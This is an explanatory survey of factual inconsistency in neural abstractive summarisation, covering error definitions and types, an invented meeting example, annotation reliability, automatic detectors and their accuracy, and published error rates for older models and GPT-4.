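# Factual inconsistency in neural abstractive summarisation: how often it occurs, why long inputs make it worse, and what reduces it

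## What counts as a factual inconsistency

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a long text, such as a news article or a meeting transcript. An extractive program copies the most important sentences. An abstractive program writes new sentences, as a language model does when asked for a summary. A factual inconsistency is a statement in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support. Many researchers call this a hallucination.

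Cao (2021), in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*, points out that an extractive summary is mostly consistent with its source because every sentence is copied from it. An abstractive summary can be much shorter and can combine facts that are pages apart in the source, but each rewording can introduce an error. One of Cao's examples is a model's summary of a news story about Valerie Braham, whose husband died in the 2015 attacks in Paris. The summary named her as one of the dead.

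A neural abstractive model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens it has already written, and then picks one. If x is the source and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

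Suppose the model has written "Karim will book the flights by". It might give "Friday" a probability of 0.93 and "Thursday" 0.02. If it picks "Thursday", the sentence will read just as smoothly. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of its word probabilities, and none of these measures whether the source supports the finished sentence.

### A meeting and its summary

The following extract is invented. Three colleagues discuss a workshop and then their office lease.

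| Turn | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | The workshop is in Lisbon this year. We have forty places, and the venue wants a deposit by 3 March. |
| 2 | Karim | Thirty-one people have signed up so far. |
| 3 | Joan | I'm worried about the fares. They've gone up by a third since last year. |
| 4 | Ruth | Then let's get the flights booked this week. Karim, can you do it? |
| 5 | Karim | Yes, by Friday. |
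| 6 | Joan | The other thing is the office lease. It runs out in September, and I think we could move to a smaller floor. |
| 7 | Karim | Maybe. I'd want to see the figures first. |
| 8 | Ruth | Let's come back to it next month. |

A model might summarise the extract in five sentences, of which only one is free of error.

| Summary sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Karim will book the flights to Lisbon by Friday. | Correct | Turns 1, 4 and 5 together support it. |
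| Forty people have signed up for the workshop. | Intrinsic error | Forty is the number of places; thirty-one people have signed up. |
| The workshop is in Lisbon, which hosted the World Exposition in 1998. | Extrinsic error, though true | Lisbon did host it, but nobody in the meeting mentioned it. |
| Ruth warned that fares have risen by a third. | Wrong speaker | Joan gave the warning. |
| The lease runs out in September, and the team will move to a smaller floor. | Proposal reported as a decision | Joan suggested a move, and Ruth put the question off. |

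An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic error adds something that is not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced these terms to summarisation research. The wrong speaker and the premature decision are both intrinsic errors, because the model built them from material in the transcript.

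Definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors vary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts an error as intrinsic only if it contradicts the source, and as extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. Under this definition, the sentence about the smaller floor is hard to classify, because nobody at the meeting ruled the move out and so the transcript does not strictly contradict it. Studies that report separate intrinsic and extrinsic rates may therefore classify the same sentence differently, which makes their total error rates easier to compare than the separate rates.

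### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true in the world. A summary can be either one without the other. Suppose a source reports Joan's warning that fares have risen by a third, but she has misread them and they have risen by only a tenth. A summary that repeats her warning is faithful but gets the size of the rise wrong. Cao similarly notes that a summary can be perfectly consistent with a news article that is full of mistakes. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the opposite case, in which the source says Google was founded in 2001. A model that writes 1998 gives the correct date but is unfaithful because the source doesn't support it.

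A summary's factual consistency is judged only against its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why the standard should be set beforehand. A model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answers that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might accept it. The paper argues that every evaluation should name its reference "world" and a rule for settling conflicts between sources of information. In its worked case of summarisation, the world is the document, and no outside knowledge may override it.

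People disagree most about true additions such as the World Exposition. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on an understanding of the game. Ji and colleagues say such additions can be informative, but note that most researchers treat them with caution because they can't be verified from the source. The strict rule seems better for meeting minutes. People read minutes to learn what their colleagues said, so including a remark nobody made misreports the meeting, even if the remark is true.

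The strict rule has a cost of its own, because ordinary paraphrase leans on background knowledge all the time. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus "collected his sixth" green jacket. A model wrote that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf know that the jacket goes to the winner and see a plain paraphrase; other readers find a claim with no support. To deal with such cases Ding and colleagues define their labels by entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Let D be the source, E outside knowledge and s the summary sentence:

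- s is supported if D entails s. The support is explicit if every event, relation or state in s has an equivalent in D, and implicit otherwise.
- s is contradicting if D entails that s is false.
- s is "Out-Dependent" if D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- s is fabricated if D does not contradict it and even D and E together do not entail it.

The middle category is large. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences from several models and found that about 15% contradicted the source or were fabricated, and a further 9% were Out-Dependent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% fell into the uncertain categories, which are mostly Out-Dependent. A strict judge who counted the uncertain sentences as errors would therefore report an error rate of about 22% for GPT-5, while a lenient judge would report about 6%.

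### Errors and omissions

The five-sentence summary also omits the deposit deadline of 3 March and Ruth's decision to return to the lease next month. These omissions count against completeness, the share of the source's key facts that the summary includes, but they are not inconsistencies. The annotators' instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) state that a sentence remains consistent even if it omits details. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) also score completeness separately in *TOFUEVAL*, a test set of summaries of interviews and council meetings.

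Distinguishing errors from omissions matters when comparing models, because a model can lower its error rate by writing less. The summary "Karim will book the flights" contains no error but is of little use to anyone who missed the meeting.

Leaving out words does produce an error in one case, when the words qualify a claim. Joan said "I think we could move", so a summary without the qualification makes a stronger claim than she did. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone extracting claims for checking to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". A checker that reduces both Joan's remark and the summary sentence to "move to a smaller floor" will miss the difference.

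### The basic types of error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors by the part of the statement that is wrong. The main types are below, with examples from the invented meeting.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | Karim will cancel the flights. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | Ruth will book the flights. |
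| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or degree of certainty | Karim will book the flights by Monday. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | Joan is worried about fares. She will book the flights. |
| Discourse link | The order or causal relation between statements | The team may leave its floor because fares have risen. |
| Out of article | The source does not contain the information | Lisbon hosted the World Exposition in 1998. |

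The wrong speaker in the summary above is an entity error. Reporting the proposal as a decision is a circumstance error, because Pagnoni and colleagues include modality (the difference between "could" and "will") under that heading. Other datasets classify errors differently, and *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) merges several schemes into combined labels such as "intrinsic-predicate". For dialogue, Tang and colleagues add types such as reporting a speaker's opinion as fact.

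### Tests of recall measure something else

Many published "hallucination rates" come from tests in which a model answers questions from what it learned in training, without a source, rather than summarising a text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces three such tests: short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, requests for longer answers, and questions about things that do not exist. To score well, a model must remember accurately and decline to answer when it does not know.

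Summarising differs from recall because the model is given the information it needs. Bang and colleagues illustrate this with a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Paris" when asked where the document says the games took place is right about the world but has failed the task. Excellent recall does not prevent this error, so a recall test score, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how well a model summarises.

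The terminology adds to the confusion. *HalluLens* calls a hallucination "extrinsic" if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" if it departs from the input in any way, including by adding unsupported information. Under those definitions, the remark about the World Exposition would be intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

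### Three rates for the same errors

Even with an agreed definition, researchers commonly count errors in three ways. The fact-level rate is the share of atomic facts (short statements that each make a single claim) that are wrong. The sentence-level rate is the share of sentences with at least one error, and the summary-level rate is the share of summaries with at least one. Tang and colleagues, for instance, call a sentence consistent if the document states or implies it, and a summary consistent only if all its sentences are.

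Getting atomic facts requires splitting sentences. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, instructs a language model to do this under four rules: the facts together must preserve all the information, and each must make exactly one claim, be understandable alone (with "Mark" in place of "he") and be a plain declarative sentence. The invented summary splits into ten facts. The sentence about Karim holds three (he will book the flights, they go to Lisbon, he will do it by Friday), the one about sign-ups holds one, and the others hold two each. Four of the ten facts are wrong, which gives a fact-level rate of 40%, compared with a sentence-level rate of 80% and a summary-level rate of 100%.

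The fact-level figure also depends on how finely one splits the summary into facts. If the sentence about Karim counts as a single fact, the summary has eight facts and the rate becomes 50%. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that researchers rarely define an atomic fact rigorously, and cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced averages from 20.2 to 32.9 facts per biography.

A simple formula links the fact-level and summary-level rates. Let p be the probability that a given fact is wrong and n the number of facts in the summary. One fact is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that an error in one fact makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all n facts are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hence

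P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each fact in a summary has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Then 18% of summaries with 10 facts would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 55% of summaries with 40 facts. The error rate per fact is the same in both cases, but the 40-fact summaries have more facts that could be wrong. To bring their figure down to 18%, the model would have to cut its error rate per fact to about 0.5%.

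Errors are only approximately independent, as the data from Tang and colleagues show when sentences are counted instead of facts. Their 1,479 summaries contain 3,966 sentences, or about 2.7 each. When the models summarised a marginal topic, one that the transcript covers only briefly, 27.8% of sentences were wrong. If errors were independent and those summaries were about as long as the rest, 58% of them would contain an error. The observed figures were 46.0% for interviews and 43.6% for council meetings. Errors evidently cluster, so some summaries have several and more summaries than expected have none. Part of the gap arises from pooling five models of unequal quality, but there is also a gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo alone. On marginal topics in interviews, 13.6% of its sentences were wrong, so about 32% of its summaries would contain an error if errors were independent, compared with 27.2% observed.

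Errors can cluster without one causing the next, because when a transcript contains little about a topic, every sentence about that topic is at risk. Ding and colleagues looked for a direct effect by estimating how likely a sentence is to be unfaithful given the label of the sentence before it. The dependence was weak, with overlapping confidence intervals, so their data are compatible with a modest effect but not a strong one.

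The value of p may also vary within a summary, so *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) measures faithfulness separately for different parts of long summaries. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to applying the same formula to tokens. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. Clustering makes the formula overstate the share of faulty summaries, but if p rises towards the end of a summary, a rate measured on short summaries would underestimate the rate in long ones.

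## How errors are detected and how reliable the counts are

Every published error rate depends on comparing summaries with their sources. Human annotators set the standard for that comparison. Researchers use the annotators' labels to count errors directly and to test automatic detectors, which cost far less per summary.

### Human annotation

An annotator usually decides, sentence by sentence, whether the source supports the summary. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, entail or "heavily" imply it. Annotators have to judge what "heavily" means, so one might accept "the team will move to a smaller floor" as implied by the invented meeting, and another might mark it as wrong.

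Researchers measure agreement with statistics that equal 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of 0.58 for the news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues labelled. Specialists do little better on hard cases. For *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), eleven annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, labelled summaries of short passages. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.75 for the clear cases but only to 0.58 when the labels included a doubtful category.

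Long sources make summaries harder to check because an annotator can confirm a statement by finding one passage that supports it, but must be satisfied that no such passage exists anywhere in the source before rejecting it as unsupported. Most of the annotators whom Krishna and colleagues questioned said they needed to read the whole source, and nearly all of them also ran keyword searches. On stories of about 5,000 words, they took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and 116 seconds per clause for the first five. Highlighting the passages most likely to be relevant did not make them faster overall or more accurate. This workload helps explain why 73% of the 162 papers on long summaries that the study surveyed reported no human evaluation of long summaries.

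Annotators agreed more closely when they judged smaller units of text. When they rated whole summaries on a 100-point scale, their scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points. This fell to 7.8 when they judged each clause as right or wrong and Krishna and colleagues averaged the verdicts. Labelling only half of the clauses saved money and ranked the summaries in much the same order, but it raised the spread by 30% to 40%.

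Crowdsourced annotation can be very unreliable. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in one-sentence hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer texts. Only 24% of the workers passed two checks containing an obvious error. Experts then examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse for longer source texts, and the researchers suspect that workers marked information as unsupported when they could not find it quickly. If so, poor annotation of long sources inflates the measured error rate.

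Even respected datasets contain wrong labels. *TRUE* (2022) compares twelve detection methods on eleven annotated datasets and re-examines 80 cases in which the three best methods all disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 cases, 10 labels were wrong, so a perfect detector would have scored about 90% on that sample.

### Why word overlap misses errors

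ROUGE, a conventional automatic score for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Suppose the reference for the invented meeting contains the sentence "Thirty-one people have signed up for the workshop". The false sentence "Forty people have signed up for the workshop" shares seven of its eight words with the reference. The true sentence "So far 31 participants are registered" shares none, so ROUGE scores it lower than the false one.

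In tests by Song and colleagues, three versions of ROUGE correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.18 to 0.38, against 0.83 for an entailment-based detector. *TRUE* compares methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. Simple word overlap with the source reached 64% and the best entailment method 81.5%. Overlap can even favour false texts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU* (2026) notes that in HaluEval, a dataset of deliberately plausible errors, the false texts tend to share more words with the source than the faithful ones do.

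The hotel study is an exception, because word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with the share of people who saw an error, almost as high as the 0.67 of the best entailment model. The kind of error probably explains this. In one false sentence, a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River, and invented details like this introduce words that the source lacks. Intrinsic errors reuse the source's words, so word overlap is poor at detecting them in sentences such as "Ruth warned that fares have risen by a third".

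### How detectors work

**Entailment models.** An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Many such models accept only short inputs, so a detector has to break up the source. SummaC, one of the methods in *TRUE*, follows four steps:

1. Split the source into chunks d₁, d₂, … and the summary into sentences s₁, …, sₘ.
2. Compute the entailment probability e(dᵢ, sⱼ) for every pair of chunk and sentence.
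3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability, because one supporting chunk is enough.
4. Average these maxima over the m sentences.

In symbols, the score is (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ). The table applies this procedure to the faulty summary of the invented meeting. The probabilities are also invented, and the transcript is split where the topic changes.

| Summary sentence | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–8 | Maximum |
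|---|---|---|---|
| Karim will book the flights to Lisbon by Friday. | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Forty people have signed up for the workshop. | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The workshop is in Lisbon, which hosted the World Exposition in 1998. | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Ruth warned that fares have risen by a third. | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| The lease runs out in September, and the team will move to a smaller floor. | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

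The average is 0.41, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject the summary. But if only the sentence about sign-ups were wrong and the other four had each scored 0.96, the average would be 0.78 and the summary would pass. Using the lowest sentence score would catch that error, but it would also reject more summaries that have no errors.

Chunk size matters too. If each turn were its own chunk, no chunk would support the sentence about Karim, because the destination, the request and the deadline come from three different turns. Larger chunks keep such evidence together but lengthen the model's input. In *TRUE*, the three best methods became less accurate once the source exceeded 200 tokens, although two of them still had an AUC above 82.5% on texts of more than 500 tokens.

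**Question answering.** This kind of detector picks out names, numbers and phrases in the summary and writes a question that each one answers. A second model answers the same questions from the source, and the detector compares the answers. For the sentence about sign-ups, the question might be "How many people have signed up?", and the answer would be forty from the summary but thirty-one from the source. A question about the World Exposition would have no answer in the source. The method has trouble when one detail of a long sentence is wrong, because most of the questions still get matching answers. *TRUE* gives the example of a summary that said police questioned a French politician's wife over claims that she had "worked illegally", when the source had said she was paid for fake work. Entailment and question answering tend to fail on different cases, and averaging the scores of two entailment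 methods and one question-answering method raised the AUC from 81.5% to 86%.

**Small trained checkers.** A developer can also train a small model just to detect these errors, if there are enough examples to learn from. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a way to generate them. For each atomic fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply the fact only when combined. It then writes a document that contains all of these sentences and so supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence gives a nearly identical document that does not support it. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes sentences one at a time. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten datasets at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

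The paper's example shows why a checker has to combine evidence from several speakers. In an interview, Lin says that some airlines will blame weather and labour problems that they cannot control. Trippler replies, "Weather, I understand", but then tells the airlines to sort out their labour problems. A model's summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong about the weather, but a checker can see this only by reading Trippler's reply together with Lin's remark.

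HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a small checker from the software company Vectara, which uses it to rank language models on a public leaderboard. It gives each summary a score from 0 (no support in the source) to 1 (full support). Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, which compares two versions of HHEM, counts a score of 0.5 or below as a hallucination.

**Language models as judges.** A general language model can also check a summary for factual errors when prompted with the source, the summary and instructions. Some prompts have the model split the summary into atomic facts and check each one. FineSurE, the method of Song and colleagues, works on whole sentences. The model labels each sentence with one of seven error types, "other error" or "no error", and gives a reason. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences with no error. To measure completeness, the model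 separately matches a list of key facts against the summary.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge, which uses a judge model to detect errors. Before the model assesses a summary, it is given up to nine other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked and explained the errors.

### How accurate the detectors are

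A detector's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy can mislead when most summaries in a dataset are faithful. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) uses a set of news summaries of which 89.8% are faithful. A detector that passed all of them would have an accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. MiniCheck scored 69.9% on that set.

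Detectors' scores depend heavily on the material. FineSurE with GPT-4 reached 86.4% on sentences from the news summaries of Pagnoni and colleagues. Tamber and colleagues ran many detectors on four datasets and found lower scores. GPT-4o with its best prompt averaged 77.4%, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck 73.5%, and the open version of HHEM 65.8%. Splitting summaries into separate claims before checking them raised HHEM's average slightly but lowered MiniCheck's, so the extra step has no reliable benefit.

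FaithBench is the hardest of the four datasets by design. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors, HHEM and GPT-4o among them, over summaries by ten language models and kept the articles on which the detectors disagreed most. Annotators then used three labels for possible errors:

- "unwanted", for a clear error that contradicts the source or adds something neither supported nor true;
- "benign", for an addition that the source does not support but that a reader would accept, such as the remark about the World Exposition;
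- "questionable", for cases on which reasonable people may differ.

When unwanted and questionable summaries were both counted as errors, no detector exceeded 58% balanced accuracy. This is a poor guide to everyday performance, because the selection removed the easy cases and disadvantaged the detectors used to make it. The labels also explain part of the poor results. When Tamber and colleagues later left out the benign and questionable summaries and used the label most annotators had chosen, GPT-4o's score, with a prompt from the same earlier study, rose from 56.3% to 62.5%.

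On this cleaner version, FaithJudge reached 84.0%, while HHEM scored 52.6% on whole summaries and 66.7% on separate claims. FaithJudge used OpenAI's o3-mini as its judge, which scored no more than 68.8% without the annotated examples, so most of the gain came from the human annotations. The method therefore suits a leaderboard on which many models summarise the same articles, but not the minutes of a new meeting, which come with no annotated summaries to learn from.

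All of these sources are short. FaithBench passages are mostly 106 to 380 words long. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, therefore assembled LongFormFact, which combines eight human-labelled datasets with average source lengths from about 770 to 7,600 words. GPT-4o did best when it read the whole source, with an average balanced accuracy of 64.1%. The larger MiniCheck reached 63.3% when it checked each document or section separately and kept the highest score. Averaging the scores instead gave 58.1%, and splitting the source into fixed-length chunks gave 59.6%.

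Accuracy varied widely around these averages. Both detectors scored about 80% or more on medical articles, but that dataset has only 40 summaries. On 90 summaries of meetings, GPT-4o scored 64.3% and MiniCheck at best 55.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy also shifted by up to 7.8 points when Wan and colleagues changed the order of the documents in a dataset where the order had no meaning.

Newer models do better on much longer texts. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of long stretches of Chinese and English fiction, with equal numbers of sound and faulty summaries at each length. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

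| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

*LongNovel* describes a decline in accuracy with length, which most of the detectors show but DeepSeek's model does not. With only 100 summaries at the greatest length, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 75% to 90% for DeepSeek's model, 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and 58% to 76% for Claude. MiniCheck could fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the test counts an answer without a valid score as wrong.

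Part of Qwen3-8B's improvement from training may come from learning to recognise the kind of planted error used in the test. Language models planted many of the test errors by rewriting human summaries to make them false, and the training data contain errors planted in the same way. When the training data contained only naturally occurring errors, the model scored 57.7% at 16,000 tokens, hardly better than without training. At 100,000 tokens its score still rose to 71%, so the training also seems to teach the model to handle long inputs.

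Splitting a long source does not reliably help these judges. *LongNovel* also tests a method that checks each piece of the summary against a matching passage of the novel and accepts the summary only if every piece passes. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83% but lowered an older DeepSeek model's from 68% to 51%. A judge's mistakes add up over the pieces. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound piece, only 36% of sound 20-piece summaries would pass. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) instead trains a detector to read the whole text at once, since the evidence for a claim may be anywhere in it.

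*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise finds ample room for improvement in detecting errors in answers and summaries based on retrieved documents. It also finds that an ordinary language model used as a judge competes well with specialised detectors. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that language models judge dialogue summaries poorly, so the choice of judge and material matters.

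### How detector error distorts a reported rate

A detector's mistakes do not cancel out. Let t be the true share of faulty summaries. The detector flags some of the faulty ones and also some of the sound ones, so

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, better than most of those above. If 3% of summaries are faulty, it correctly flags 2.1% of all summaries and wrongly flags another 4.85%. The observed rate is then about 7%, more than twice the true rate, and about 70% of the flagged summaries are sound. Similarly, most of the small detectors in *TrueBrief* (2026) caught between 72% and 79% of the hallucinations in a set of summaries, but only about 31% of their alarms were correct.

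At high true rates, missed errors outnumber false alarms, so the observed rate is too low. The two balance when the true rate t = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is about 14% for the detector in the example. On a difficult test set with a true rate of 66%, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones, giving an observed rate of 58%. Its sensitivity was 0.81 and its specificity 0.87. With the same values, the observed rate would be about 15% for a model whose true rate was 3%. FaithJudge's specificity is probably higher on ordinary articles, but a test set of hard ones can't show this.

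If the sensitivity and specificity are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the true rate is low, the correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. An observed rate of 6.95% implies a true rate of 3% if specificity is 0.95, but 4.5% if it is 0.96 and 1.5% if it is 0.94. At 0.93, the formula gives a number just below zero. To estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,800 sound summaries. The summaries would have to be of the kind of text in question, since accuracy varies so much between datasets.

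### Which comparisons survive

A large difference between two models' error rates still shows if the same detector checks both on the same sources. With the detector from the example, true rates of 3% and 15% would appear as about 7% and 15%, so the order is right but a fivefold difference looks like a twofold one.

Small differences between models are usually hard to detect. True rates of 2% and 4% would appear as 6.3% and 7.6%, and if each model summarised 1,000 texts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Testing more texts would solve this only if the detector is equally accurate for both models, and it may not be. *LongNovel* reports that judges sometimes mistake a change of wording for an error, so a model that paraphrases freely may get more false alarms than one that copies. Tamber and colleagues compared rankings of ten models on the FaithBench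 articles with the ranking from human labels. Vectara's leaderboard, which used HHEM, put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, and FaithJudge put 6.

Even when people label the errors instead of a detector, a model's rank can depend on which errors count. In *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of the ten models when only unwanted errors counted, and tied for seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too.

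Error rates from different detectors are not comparable. On the same hotel texts, GPT-4o marked far more errors than human annotators, and o3-mini marked far fewer. A reader comparing a study that used GPT-4o with a later one that used o3-mini might wrongly conclude that the summaries had improved.

Comparing short and long sources is risky even with a single detector, because the detector's accuracy can change with source length. Vectara tested the open version of HHEM on the interviews and council meetings of Tang and colleagues, split into short and long sources at 4,608 characters. The sensitivities below are Vectara's, and the specificities are calculated from its balanced accuracy figures. The last column shows the formula's result, assuming a true error rate of 20% in every row.

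| Sources | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter interviews | 0.53 | 0.91 | 18% |
| Longer interviews | 0.33 | 0.92 | 13% |
| Shorter meetings | 0.35 | 0.92 | 13% |
| Longer meetings | 0.67 | 0.90 | 21% |

Even if the true error rate did not change with length, summaries of longer interviews would seem to contain fewer errors and summaries of longer meetings more. Vectara's commercial version was steadier on interviews, where its balanced accuracy stayed at about 78%, but its accuracy on meetings also rose with length, from 78% to 86%. A study that reports a modest effect of source length therefore needs human labels at each length, or separate measurements of its detector's accuracy on short and long sources.

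## How often errors occur, and whether better models make fewer

Published error rates for news summaries range from above 90% to below 1%. The lowest rates come from newer models, but also from tests that used different articles, instructions and judges. Measuring progress fairly requires testing old and new models in the same way.

### News summaries before large language models

Ziqiang Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Faithful to the Original*, estimated that false facts appeared in about 30% of the headlines that a leading neural system of the time generated from the first sentences of news stories. Falke and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, reported errors in about 25% of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (the CNN/DailyMail collection). Both figures are based on human judgements and give the share of summaries with at least one error.

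Maynez and colleagues found far higher rates on XSum, a collection of BBC articles whose reference summaries are the single sentences that journalists wrote to introduce the articles. For each of 500 articles, three trained annotators marked unsupported words in five summaries, four by models and one by the journalist. A summary counted as faulty only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. The table gives the percentage of faulty summaries.

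| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network, which can copy source words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The journalists did no better overall than the models because an introductory sentence often contains a name or date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and XSum treats only the rest as the source. One reference summary, for example, dated the London mayoral election to 2016, a year that doesn't appear in the source. The journalists did make clearly fewer intrinsic errors than every model.

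Pretraining means training a model on large amounts of general text before teaching it to summarise. It lowered the overall error rate from 79.3% to 73.1%, but the separate differences in intrinsic and extrinsic errors were not significant at the 1% level. Pretraining had a clearer effect on the share of summaries that were faithful, true or both, which rose from 25.3% to 34.7%. Annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether unsupported statements were true. About two thirds of the gain came from summaries with no unsupported statements, and the rest from summaries whose unsupported statements were true. Only about one in ten of the pretrained model's unfaithful summaries were true.

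Pagnoni and colleagues applied the same annotation scheme to both news collections and found errors in 92% of the model summaries from XSum and 43% of those from CNN/DailyMail, where a model can do well by copying sentences. On CNN/DailyMail, the pretrained models BERTSum and BART had error rates of 23% and 27%. The choice of collection therefore changed the error rate far more than pretraining did in the XSum comparison.

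### GPT-4 and human writers

The first large language models could summarise without being trained on a particular collection of summaries. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human writers on five tasks, using 50 sources per task that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. Annotators counted the sentences that contained an error. The intrinsic counts below are calculated from the reported shares and rounded.

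| Task | GPT-4: faulty sentences | of which intrinsic | Human: faulty sentences | of which intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One news article | 8 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Several news articles | 5 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| English news summarised in Chinese | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Computer code | 9 | 6 | 46 | 5 |

These counts are not adjusted for summary length, so a writer of longer summaries has more chances to make a mistake. They do limit the share of summaries that can contain an error. GPT-4's eight faulty sentences can appear in at most eight of the 50 single-article summaries, or 16%.

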